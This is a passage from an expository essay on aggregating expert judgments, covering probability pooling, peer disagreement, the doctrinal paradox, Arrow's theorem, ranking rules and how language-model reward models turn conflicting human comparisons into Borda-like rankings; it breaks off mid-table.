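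Even when the full calculation is out of reach, it limits when the doctor can use an average. Suppose she would adopt either specialist's probability if she heard only that one. Elkin and Pettigrew report that she can't then consistently adopt the average of the two whenever she hears both, unless she is certain that they will agree. For example, suppose the first specialist says 80%. For 80% to be her right response before she hears the second, she must expect the average of the two reports to be 80%, so she must also expect the second report to be 80% on average. The same must hold for every possible report from either specialist, which is possible only if the two reports are always equal.

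In the earlier example with separate evidence and a prior of 50%, she should instead expect the second report to average 61% after a first report of 80%. The second report will be 80% with probability 0.68 and 20% with probability 0.32. A second report of 80% is therefore higher than she expected and should make her more confident.

### Pushing an average towards 0 or 1

A decision-maker who can't build the full model can average the probabilities and then move the result away from 50%, which is called *extremising*. One version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor. A factor of 1 gives geometric pooling, and a factor equal to the number of evaluators gives multiplicative pooling. Factors in between suit evaluators whose evidence partly overlaps.

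In one simple model, the right factor is the effective number of evaluators. The model assumes a prior of 50%, normally distributed evidence of equal quality, and the same correlation between every pair once the true answer is fixed. Here is what the doctor should conclude if five specialists all say 70%:

| Correlation | Factor | Extremised probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 95% |
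| 0.4 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Calibrated evaluators can need this correction too. In the earlier example of two perfectly calibrated specialists, one said 10% for every spot, while the other, who had seen older scans, said 40% for some spots and 2.5% for the rest. The average of their probabilities is 25% for the first group, where 40% of the spots were cancer, and 6.25% for the second, where 2.5% were. The average is too cautious in both groups because it mixes the better-informed opinion with a less informed one.

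The example also shows how extremising can go wrong. The doctor should raise the average from 25% to 40% because it needs to move away from the prior, which is 10%. A rule that pushes every figure away from 50% would lower it instead. That rule is suitable only when the prior is close to 50%.

Extremising can also make the average less accurate when evaluators are overconfident. If only 60% of the spots that specialists rate as 80% likely to be cancer turn out to be cancer, the average is already too high, and extremising raises it further. The doctor can't work out from theory whether overlap and overconfidence outweigh the benefit of extremising for her own panel, so she has to try several factors on past cases with known answers and test the best one on cases she didn't use to choose it. She should repeat the test if the specialists begin to discuss cases with one another, because the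 more information they share, the smaller the factor should be.

### Adding one's own opinion

If the doctor has examined the patient herself, she has her own opinion to combine with the ones she has received. Suppose the prior is 10%, the patient's history has moved her to 30%, and a specialist who has seen only the scan says 40%. If the history and the scan are separate evidence, correcting for the shared prior gives 72%, which is higher than either opinion, while averaging would give 35%.

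Another drawback of repeated averaging is that the result depends on the order in which she hears the advisers. Suppose she starts at 40% and moves halfway towards each adviser in turn. If the first says 80% and the second 20%, she goes to 60% and then back to 40%. If she hears them in the opposite order, she goes to 30% and then to 55%. With multiplicative pooling she ends at 40% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, favour multiplicative pooling because it makes the order irrelevant, even when the new opinion also changes her opinions on other matters. On a single question, she could also avoid the order problem by averaging her own opinion and both advisers' opinions at once. If she is at 40% and reads a columnist who says 80%, multiplicative pooling gives about 73%, compared with 60% from averaging. But if she and the columnist relied on the same facts, the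 73% counts those facts twice.

Philosophers have concentrated on that last situation, in which two people have the same evidence, consider each other equally good at judging it, and still disagree. They call two such people *epistemic peers*.

### The equal weight view

Elkin and Pettigrew quote a case from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends share a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another that each owes $45. Christensen thinks the two friends should now consider both answers equally likely. Neither can dismiss the other by pointing to her own calculation, since that calculation is what the disagreement is about. He concludes that people who disagree must assess the explanations for their disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the question.

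Suppose two friends work out the same sum, each gets such sums right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will give different answers about 9.75% of the time. When they do, each has a 49% chance of being right, and there is a 3% chance that both are wrong. So each friend's confidence in their own answer should fall from 95% to 49%.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the *equal weight view*, which says that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. He argues that rejecting it leads to absurd results. Suppose two peers disagree 20 times, and one of them gives her own answer a 70% chance each time. She will expect to have been right in about 14 cases. She could then conclude that she is the better judge without checking any of the answers.

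Elga also considers two objections to his own view. One is that it seems to require spinelessness. Clever and well-informed people disagree about most political and philosophical questions, so you would have to suspend judgment on nearly all of them. The other is that it leaves too little room for self-trust, since your own careful thinking would count for only a hundredth of the total if you had 99 peers. He denies that the view leads to general suspension of judgment, because it applies only to people whose judgment you consider as good as your own on the question at hand, and it implies nothing about how many such people there are. He also notes that with many peers, you should consider how independently they reached their conclusions.

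Equal weight doesn't have to mean averaging. In another of Christensen's cases, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would make her less sure, which would be strange. If each of them is right about as often as these figures suggest, and their mistakes are independent, their agreement raises the probability to 99.9%. The case also limits Dietrich and List's claim that people with the same information who agree have no reason to change their probability. The claim holds if the 97% reflects only what the evidence supports. But if it includes a 3% chance that she made a mistake, her colleague's matching answer makes a mistake less likely.

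Two papers found other problems in stating the view exactly. *What is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) argues that several obvious ways to define equal weight are untenable. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) shows that in Elga's version the result can depend on whether you learn of the disagreement before or after other evidence, much as it did for Daniel and Fang. Weatherson points out that philosophers dispute the view itself, so by its own standard, someone who holds it should become less sure of it on meeting peers who reject it. That makes it hard to be confident of the view, but doesn't show that it is false.

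### The total evidence view

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal weight view but accepts that it looks right in simple cases. If two people have equally good thermometers that show 68 and 72 degrees, neither should favor her own reading just because it is hers. The same goes for two people at a finish line who each think a different horse won.

Kelly's first doubt concerns people who disagree only slightly. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis 70% and another, with the same evidence, gives it slightly less, and each accepts that the other's figure is also reasonable. Kelly sees no reason for either to move. A defender of equal weight can answer that such a case is impossible, because any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence (the *uniqueness thesis*). Kelly finds this thesis less plausible the more finely we measure confidence, yet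 he thinks the equal weight view needs fine measurement. An agnostic at 50% and an atheist who gives the existence of God 10% can split the difference at 30%, but if they described their views only as "undecided" and "no", there would be no midpoint.

Kelly's own proposal is the *total evidence view*. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain it, each person should consider both the original evidence and what the disagreement suggests about her own reasoning. Sometimes she should change her estimate a lot, and sometimes hardly at all. Suppose two specialists study the same scan, which supports a 30% chance of cancer. One says 30% and the other says 90%. If equal weight means averaging, both should move to 60%. On Kelly's view, the scan still counts, so the specialist who read it correctly may justifiably move less than halfway, and her colleague should move further.

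Defenders of equal weight can reply that neither specialist can tell which of them read the evidence correctly, and the one who is wrong will feel just as entitled to keep their original judgment. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kelly's view is about what the evidence supports, while the equal weight view is advice that someone can follow without already knowing who made the mistake.

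A doctor who hears both opinions can ask each specialist which features of the scan led to their figure, or pay for a third reading, though neither view requires this. Similarly, the friends in the restaurant can use a calculator. If the doctor can't check, and the two specialists have equally good records on scans like this one, she has no basis for giving either opinion more weight.

### When a peer says that 2 + 2 is not 4

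The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to the equal weight view with a case about planning a conference with Harry, a colleague she has known for six years. She says that two people are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, which makes four. Harry replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. She clearly shouldn't drop to 50% confidence that it does. Lackey concludes that how well justified a belief is can matter more than the symmetry between two people, and that Christensen is wrong to demand an assessment independent of one's own reasoning.

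One reply is that Harry's answer shows he isn't a peer on this occasion. Elga similarly argues that if a trusted weather forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that something is wrong with her rather than believe her. To work out how far to lower your opinion of Harry, Elkin and Pettigrew suggest using a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which an unreliable witness answers at random.

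Suppose Harry denies that 2 + 2 is 4. Beforehand, there was a 1% chance that he would be answering at random, perhaps because he was joking or drunk. You know that you are neither. If he is sober and sincere, he would deny it perhaps once in a million times, compared with half the time if he is answering at random. His denial therefore raises the chance that he is answering at random from 1% to 99.98%.

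The same calculation gives a different result in the restaurant. A careful friend will reach a different total from yours 9.75% of the time, and one who answers at random nearly always will. The disagreement therefore raises the chance that she is answering at random only from 1% to 9%. Your total then has a 53% chance of being right and hers 44%, so the two deserve close to equal weight.

Lackey could object that the reply relies on the reasoning it was supposed to set aside, because you must already be sure that 2 + 2 is 4 to know that a sober person would almost never deny it. Christensen's defenders can reply that even before you heard Harry's answer, you could have predicted how rarely people get such sums wrong. Elkin and Pettigrew suspect that part of the dispute is about who counts as a peer.

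## Combining verdicts on linked questions

So far, the evaluators have answered one question at a time, but many decisions depend on several linked questions. A surgeon should remove a spot only if it is cancer and the patient is fit enough for an operation. If a panel votes on both questions and on whether to operate, its answers can contradict one another even though each member's answers are consistent.

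The best-known example comes from contract law. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he did something that breaches it, and otherwise he isn't. Three judges reach these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but that the contract was never valid. By majority vote, the court would find that the defendant breached a valid contract but isn't liable. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the *doctrinal paradox*. Vacca had published a similar example in 1921, according to List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009).

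The problem also arises outside courts, and philosophers call the general version the *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects one of these premises, a different one in each case, and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each premise for it.

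Majority voting can produce contradictory verdicts whenever three or more answers are inconsistent together but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. In the court's case, these answers are "contract", "breach" and "not liable".

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit asked whether a different voting rule could avoid the problem. They considered groups that must judge at least two separate statements and the claim that both are true, and proposed these conditions:

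- **Every consistent set of opinions is admitted.** The rule has to give a result for any combination of opinions, as long as each evaluator answers every question and is consistent.
- **Evaluators count equally.** If two evaluators swap all their opinions, the result stays the same.
- **All questions are treated alike.** Whether the group accepts a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and the same pattern of support has the same effect for every statement.
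- **The result is complete and consistent.** The group answers every question, never accepts both a statement and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

They proved that no rule meets all four conditions. The court's table shows why. "Contract", "breach" and "not liable" have two supporters each. If the court counts evaluators equally and treats all questions alike, it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "liable", but a defendant can't be liable without a contract.

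The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges. We can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, so each of the three statements gains one supporter. With an even number, the judges can split equally between "liable" and "not liable", and the court must then accept both or neither.

### What later theorems added

Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, show that giving up only the condition that evaluators count equally hardly helps. Any rule that meets the other three conditions must always copy the same evaluator's answers or always reverse them. Reversing doesn't work in the court's case, because it would turn Judge 2's answers into "no contract, breach, liable". That leaves only a *dictatorship*, in which the court always copies one particular judge.

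Dietrich and List also weaken the condition that all questions are treated alike. Under their weaker condition, *independence*, the result on each question still depends only on the verdicts on that question, but the group can set different standards for different questions, such as unanimity on one and a simple majority on another. If the questions are closely enough linked, and the group must accept anything that all its members accept, dictatorship is still the only possibility. Arrow's theorem about rankings follows as a special case, because "is A better than B?", "is B better than C?" and "is A better than C?" are linked questions.

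*Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) gives the exact condition for how close the links must be. Roughly, a chain of deductions must lead from each possible answer to every other, whether on the same question or a different one. Each deduction can assume some answers to other questions.

The court's three questions don't meet this condition, because no deduction leads from a "no" to a "yes". The court can therefore avoid dictatorship by answering "yes" to a question only when all three judges do. In the table, this gives "no contract, no breach, not liable", which is consistent but overrules the majority on both premises. Dokow and Holzman report that all other independent rules for these questions also require unanimity for a "yes", but only within some fixed group of judges.

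This solution fails if we add a fourth question. Suppose the court must also say whether at least one of the two premises is true. All three judges say yes, so the court must too. But neither premise has unanimous support, so the court would also say that both are false.

The theorem has one strange exception. If the court's third question were whether the first two have the same answer, the court could accept a statement whenever an odd number of the three judges accept it. Its answers would always be consistent, but it would accept a statement with one supporter and reject one with two. Dokow and Holzman call this kind of exception "narrow and unattractive". *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends their work to rules that can reject a statement that every evaluator accepts.

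### Ways out

A panel has to let its verdicts on one question affect the result on another, leave some questions open, or give up one of the other conditions. The main options work as follows for the three judges.

| Way out | Result | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Contract, breach, liable | All questions are treated alike |
| Vote on the conclusion | Not liable, with no view on the premises | The result is complete |
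| Decide in sequence | Depends on the order | All questions are treated alike |
| Choose the nearest consistent set | Three-way tie | All questions are treated alike |
| Require more than two thirds | No verdict on anything | The result is complete |
| Let one judge decide | That judge's answers | Evaluators count equally |

**Voting on the premises.** The panel votes on the contract and the breach, then derives the conclusion from those votes. The members must first agree on which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that they may disagree. A judge who is surer of the conclusion than of either premise might prefer to reason from the conclusion back to the premises.

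The result can also depend on how finely the panel divides the premises. Suppose a job requires a degree or equivalent experience, and French or German. One panel member thinks the candidate has a degree and speaks French. Another thinks she has the experience and speaks German. A third thinks she has none of the four. If the panel votes on each qualification separately, it rejects all four and turns her down. If it votes on "degree or experience" and "French or German", it accepts both by two to one and hires her.

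**Voting on the conclusion** gives the court a consistent verdict but no agreed reasons for it. That may not matter to a surgeon who only needs to know whether to operate, but it matters more to a court whose reasons will guide later cases.

A panel can decide linked questions in sequence, treating its earlier answers as fixed. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes may commit it to cuts that most members oppose.

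In the court's case, the majority decides the first two questions put to a vote and those answers determine the third, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the judges vote on the contract and then on liability, they must conclude that there was no breach, but if they start with the breach and then vote on liability, they must conclude that there was no contract.

**Choosing the nearest consistent set.** The panel counts how many individual verdicts it would overrule by adopting each consistent set of answers, then chooses the set with the smallest total. With the three judges, adopting any one judge's answers would overrule four verdicts, and adopting "no contract, no breach, not liable" would overrule five, so the three judges' sets tie.

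Larger panels often avoid ties. Suppose two of seven judges accept both premises, three accept only the contract and two accept only the breach. The majorities are 5 to 2 for a contract, 4 to 3 for a breach and 5 to 2 against liability.

| Consistent set | Verdicts overruled |
|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 |
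| No contract, no breach, not liable | 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 |

The rule overturns the closest vote, the one on the breach. This seems sensible, but the rule gives a verdict on the conclusion as much weight as a verdict on a premise, although the conclusion only repeats what the judge has already said about the premises. For the three judges in the original table, giving verdicts on liability less weight than verdicts on the premises would break the tie in favour of "liable", while giving them more weight would break it in favour of "not liable".

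**Other ways to avoid inconsistency.** A panel can require a very large majority to accept a statement. List and Pettit report that with k questions, the accepted statements will be consistent if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Three judges with three questions would have to be unanimous, so this panel, which is not unanimous on any question, would decide nothing. Alternatively, the members could appoint a chair who decides only when their majority answers conflict.

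The problem also disappears if the judges can be placed in a single row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. With an odd number of judges, the majority answers are then those of the middle judge, who is consistent. If Judge 3 had rejected both premises, Judge 2 would be in the middle, and the court would find a contract but no breach. List and Pettit suggest that discussion may bring opinions closer to this pattern, but a panel that relies on it gives up the condition that every consistent set of opinions is admitted.

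### Which vote is more accurate?

None of these theorems establishes which solution gives the right answer most often. In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compare voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion.

Suppose three judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. A majority of them is right about a given premise 78.4% of the time.

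If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion when the majority is right about both, which happens 61% of the time (0.784 × 0.784). If the judges vote on the conclusion instead, each says "liable" with probability 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), and at least two of them do so 49% of the time.

If only one premise is true, the correct answer is "not liable". Voting on the premises gives the wrong answer if a majority accepts each premise, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.216, or 17%. If the judges vote on the conclusion, each one wrongly says "liable" with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and a majority does so 11% of the time.

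| | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| Exactly one true | 83% | 89% |
| Neither true | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the conclusion does better when a premise is false because a judge can then reach the right verdict despite misjudging the premises. If there was a contract but no breach, a judge who believes there was a breach but no contract will still correctly vote "not liable".

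In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of their work, Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask how often each method is right for the right reasons. Voting on the premises meets this standard when the majority vote on each premise is right, which happens 61% of the time whichever premises are true. Voting on the conclusion meets it when most judges are individually right about both premises, which happens 49% of the time. Voting on the premises can't do worse, because if most judges are right about both premises, the majority must be right about each. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) use a more general model and also favour voting on the premises when the reasons have to be right.

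Large panels usually make voting on the premises more attractive. Suppose both premises are true and 101 judges are each right about each premise 60% of the time. Voting on the premises gives the right conclusion about 96% of the time. But each judge accepts both premises only 36% of the time, so voting on the conclusion is right less than 1% of the time. Voting on the conclusion can fail in this way whenever judges are right about each premise less than about 71% of the time, because they are then right about both less than half the time.

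### A practical rule

With three judges, the two methods give different answers only when the votes match the pattern in the court's table, where each premise passes two to one and a different judge dissents each time. The decision-maker can therefore estimate how likely the defendant is to be liable in that case. If each premise starts at even odds, a two-to-one vote raises its probability to 70%. If the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. "Not liable" is therefore slightly more likely to be right, even though each premise is probably true.

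The best method depends on how often the premises are true. The last column shows how accurate the decision is if we calculate the probability of liability from the judges' verdicts on the premises and choose "liable" when it is above 50%.

| Chance that each premise is true | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion | Always say "not liable" | Work out the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
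| 50% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| 70% | 73.6% | 69.8% | 51.0% | 73.6% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the premises is usually more accurate than voting on the conclusion, but that the reverse can be true when the panel is small, its members aren't very reliable and the premises are rarely true. The 30% row is such a case, but there "not liable" is so likely to be correct before anyone votes that always giving that answer is more accurate than either vote.

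The decision-maker should ask for verdicts on the premises if she can, even if she cares only about the conclusion. She can then estimate the probability of each premise, combine them, and compare the result with her threshold. If wrongly holding someone liable is ten times as bad as wrongly clearing him, as in the earlier jury example, the threshold is 91%. Starting from even odds, unanimous votes for both premises would still give only 86%. If she can't do this calculation and has to choose between a vote on the premises and a vote on the conclusion, the premises are the better default, especially when the panel is large or has to give its reasons.

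She can multiply the probabilities only if the premises are independent. Suppose that in the court's past cases, both premises were true 40% of the time, neither was true 40% of the time, and each was true alone 10% of the time. Each premise still has a prior probability of 50%, but given the votes in the court's table, the probability of liability is now 72% instead of 49%.

The rule for combining verdicts also has to be reversed when one true premise is enough for the conclusion, as when a surgeon should operate if a spot is either growing or spiky. Voting on the conclusion then correctly identifies more of the spots that need an operation, and voting on the premises correctly identifies more of those that don't.

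Each way of voting also has a practical weakness. Bovens and Rabinowicz use the example of a university department that should give a lecturer a permanent job only if both her teaching and her research are good enough. If colleagues vote on the conclusion, they may ignore her teaching without anyone noticing. If they vote on the premises, a colleague who thinks only her teaching is good enough can vote "no" on both to stop her from getting the job. In the court case, Judge 2 could get the verdict he thinks right by denying that there was a contract.

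Asking judges for probabilities instead of verdicts makes the conflict less abrupt. The second part of *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2013) shows that a panel can pool probabilities for linked premises by averaging them, under conditions similar to those that lead to dictatorship with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each judge gives 90% to a premise he accepts and 20% to one he rejects, and treats the premises as independent. Averaging the judges' probabilities for each premise gives 67%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 44% probability of liability. Averaging their probabilities for liability directly gives 39%. The two results differ by only about five percentage points, and both make "not liable" the more likely answer.

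## Combining rankings and scores

A ranking is also a set of linked verdicts. Suppose a patient has three nodules and the doctor can biopsy only one today, so she asks three specialists to rank them. A specialist who ranks nodule A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

| | Most suspicious | Middle | Least suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | A | B | C |
| Specialist 2 | B | C | A |
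| Specialist 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three specialists rank nodule A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. This is called a *majority cycle*. Whichever nodule the doctor picks, two specialists consider the same other nodule more suspicious. If the specialists ranked the nodules at random, a cycle would occur 5.6% of the time (in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). Skilled specialists tend to rank the nodules similarly, so their votes should produce cycles less often.

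### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn every set of rankings into a single ranking without such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains his conditions, which are roughly these:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is itself a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
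- *Weak Pareto*: if every evaluator ranks A above B, so does the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each evaluator orders A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no evaluator whose strict preferences the result always follows.

With three or more options and at least two evaluators, no rule meets all five.

The example of the three specialists shows why, if we also assume that the rule treats all evaluators and all nodules alike. Independence then implies that a two-to-one vote has the same effect for every pair. If the majority wins, the result is the cycle above, and if the minority wins, the cycle runs the other way. Otherwise, every two-to-one vote produces a tie. But suppose two specialists rank the nodules A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then A ties with C and B ties with C, so A must tie with B, although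 all three specialists rank A above B. Arrow's proof is harder because, in place of equal treatment, he assumes only that there is no dictator.

The theorem shows only that every rule breaks at least one condition for some combination of rankings. Arrow remarked that this doesn't mean a rule will work badly all the time. Majority voting, for example, breaks only the ordering condition, and only when there is a cycle. With some questions, a cycle can't occur. If an odd number of specialists rank follow-up scans in 3, 6 or 12 months, and none of them ranks 6 months last, their majority ranking will always be consistent.

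The theorem also applies only to rankings. Numerical scores contain more information, which can help if one evaluator's scores are comparable with another's.

### Three rules on one set of rankings

Most rules for combining rankings give up independence. Three of the best known are:

- *Borda's rule* gives an option one point for every option that an evaluator ranks below it, and adds up the points from all the evaluators.
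- *Copeland's rule* gives an option one point for every other option that it beats in a majority vote.
- *Kemeny's rule* chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the evaluators' pairwise judgments.

Suppose three of the doctor's five specialists rank the nodules A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C by three to two, and B beats C by five to zero.

| | A | B | C |
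|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Copeland points | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Borda's rule puts B first and Copeland's puts A first. For Kemeny's rule, the doctor counts how many of the 15 pairwise judgments each ranking contradicts. A > B > C contradicts 4, B > A > C contradicts 5, and B > C > A contradicts 6. The other three rankings contradict at least 9 each, so Kemeny's rule, like Copeland's, puts A first.

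The result under Borda's rule depends on C, which nobody considers the most suspicious. If the doctor removes C from the list, A beats B by three points to two.

Condorcet attacked Borda's rule for this reason. In his example, which Young describes, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Borda's rule puts Paul ahead of Peter by 109 points to 101. Paul would stay ahead however many points each place earned, as long as a higher place earned more, because he has 39 first places and 31 second places, Peter has 31 and 39, and they have equally many last places. Condorcet complained that the points method uses comparisons with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul.

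Anyone who controls the list of options can exploit this. In another of Young's examples, Borda's rule ranks three options b, a, c. Adding three options that each lose to all of the original three by majority vote reverses the original order to c, a, b. Kemeny's rule ranks the original three a, b, c with or without the added options.

Kemeny's rule also breaks Arrow's independence condition, but it meets a weaker version. Options that are next to one another in the final ranking keep their order when the other options are removed. Young reports that it is the only rule that meets this weaker condition and four standard ones: it treats voters alike, treats options alike, respects unanimous preferences, and, if two groups separately reach the same ranking, gives that ranking for the combined group.

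Kemeny proposed his rule as a compromise, and left open whether to minimise the total distance from the voters' rankings or the total squared distance. Young prefers the total distance, which gives the rule described here. In his example, 21 of 41 voters rank the options a, b, c, but the squared version chooses b, a, c because squaring gives extra influence to 11 voters whose ranking, c, b, a, is far from the majority's.

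The main practical drawback of the Kemeny ranking is the time it can take to compute. Six options have only 720 possible rankings, but twenty have over two quintillion. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every long list.

### Choosing a rule by how evaluators err

As mentioned earlier, Young showed that the ranking Kemeny's rule chooses is also the one most likely to be true if the evaluators are equally accurate and their errors are independent. To see why, let p be the probability, above one half, that an evaluator orders a pair correctly. If a ranking agrees with s of the N pairwise judgments, the probability of receiving exactly those judgments when that ranking is true is:

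p^s × (1 − p)^(N − s)

Since p is greater than 1 − p, this is largest for the ranking that agrees with the most judgments, which is the Kemeny ranking.

Young applies the method to an example of Condorcet's. Sixty voters judge which of three policies reduces crime most per dollar: (a) hiring police, (b) longer prison sentences or (c) training for ex-convicts. They prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.

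| Ranking | Judgments it agrees with, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| b, c, a | 104 |
| a, b, c | 100 |
| b, a, c | 94 |
| c, a, b | 86 |
| c, b, a | 80 |
| a, c, b | 76 |

The best ranking is b, c, a, which overrides only the narrowest majority in the cycle, the 33 to 27 for a over b. If each judgment is right 60% of the time and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, this ranking has an 82% chance of being correct, and a, b, c has a 16% chance. Borda's rule also puts b first but ranks a above c.

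If evaluators differ in accuracy, Young weights each evaluator's pairwise judgments by the same log-odds formula used earlier for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the three specialists who ranked the nodules A, B, C are right about each pair 60% of the time, and the two who ranked them B, C, A are right 80% of the time. The three have a total weight of 1.22 and the two have 2.77, so the most likely ranking is B, C, A.

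The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the option most likely to be best. Young points out that Borda's rule sometimes identifies the best option more accurately. The five specialists' rankings are an example if we assume the specialists are equally accurate.

| Each pairwise judgment is right | Chance that A is the most suspicious | Chance that B is | Chance that C is |
|---|---|---|---|
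| 55% of the time | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 60% of the time | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 80% of the time | 76% | 24% | below 0.1% |

A, B, C is the most likely ranking in every row. But when the specialists are only slightly better than chance, with an accuracy below about 59%, B is more likely than A to be the most suspicious nodule, because the next two most likely rankings both put B first. A doctor who can biopsy only one nodule should compare each nodule's chance of being the most suspicious, rather than take the top of the Kemeny ranking.

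Young's model also assumes that every pair is equally easy to judge, but specialists probably confuse two similar nodules more often than an obvious cancer and a harmless spot. The Bradley-Terry model, described earlier for AI judges, allows for this by making the chance of a correct judgment depend on the difference in quality. When every evaluator has compared every pair, fitting that model ranks the options by Borda score. The doctor can therefore use her specialists' past errors to choose between the rules. Borda's rule is better supported if the errors are mostly about similar nodules, and Kemeny's if they are equally common for all pairs.

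### Averaging scores from different scales

The doctor could instead ask for suspicion scores from 1 to 10 and average them. The trouble is that people use such scales differently.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Specialist 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Specialist 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

B has the highest average, although two of the three specialists give it their lowest score. Specialist 1's scores differ by eight points and the others' by only two, so specialist 1 affects the order more than the other two combined.

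*Standardising* removes this difference. The doctor subtracts each specialist's average from that specialist's scores, then divides the results by the standard deviation of those scores. Specialist 1's scores become −1.22, 1.22 and 0, and the others' become 1.22, −1.22 and 0. The new averages are 0.41 for A, −0.41 for B and 0 for C, so A is now first.

But the width of specialist 1's range may have been informative, perhaps because specialist 1 has seen older scans that show B growing fast, while the others are nearly indifferent. Standardising also removes the overall level. If a specialist gives one patient's nodules 9, 8 and 7 and another patient's 3, 2 and 1, both sets become the same three numbers, so the doctor can no longer tell which patient is in more danger. Scores of 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9 would also become those three numbers, so trivial differences would look as large as differences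 of a full point.

Standardised scores also depend on which other items are on the list. Suppose specialist 1 gives a fourth nodule, D, a score of 5 and the others give it 1.

| Average standardised score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | |
| With D | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.37 | −1.10 |

Adding D moves B from last place to first, even though D itself comes last. Specialists 2 and 3 score D low, which raises the standard deviation of their scores, so their preference for A over B shrinks when the doctor divides by it. This is the same failure of independence that Condorcet found in Borda's rule. Scores avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem only if they are comparable between evaluators, which they are not if each evaluator's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

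A better method is to calculate each specialist's average and standard deviation from a large set of past scans that they all scored, and keep those figures fixed. The doctor can still tell the two patients apart, and adding D no longer affects the order of A and B. If she also knows which past nodules were cancer, she doesn't need to standardise. She can replace specialist 1's 9 with the share of nodules that were cancer when specialist 1 gave that score, do the same for the others, and combine the results as probabilities.

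### How language models learn from conflicting comparisons

Developers of language models combine human judgments on a large scale. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model* to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The usual reward model is Bradley-Terry. If answer y has reward r(y) and answer z has reward r(z), the predicted probability that a person prefers y is:

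σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

This treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that when people actually want different things, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score under ideal conditions. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

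The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any one reward can't improve the predictions. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives:

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side increases with r(y), since σ is increasing and the alternatives' rewards are fixed at their fitted values. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

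Suppose three out of every five people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, as the specialists ranked the nodules. The fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| | Actual share | Predicted share |
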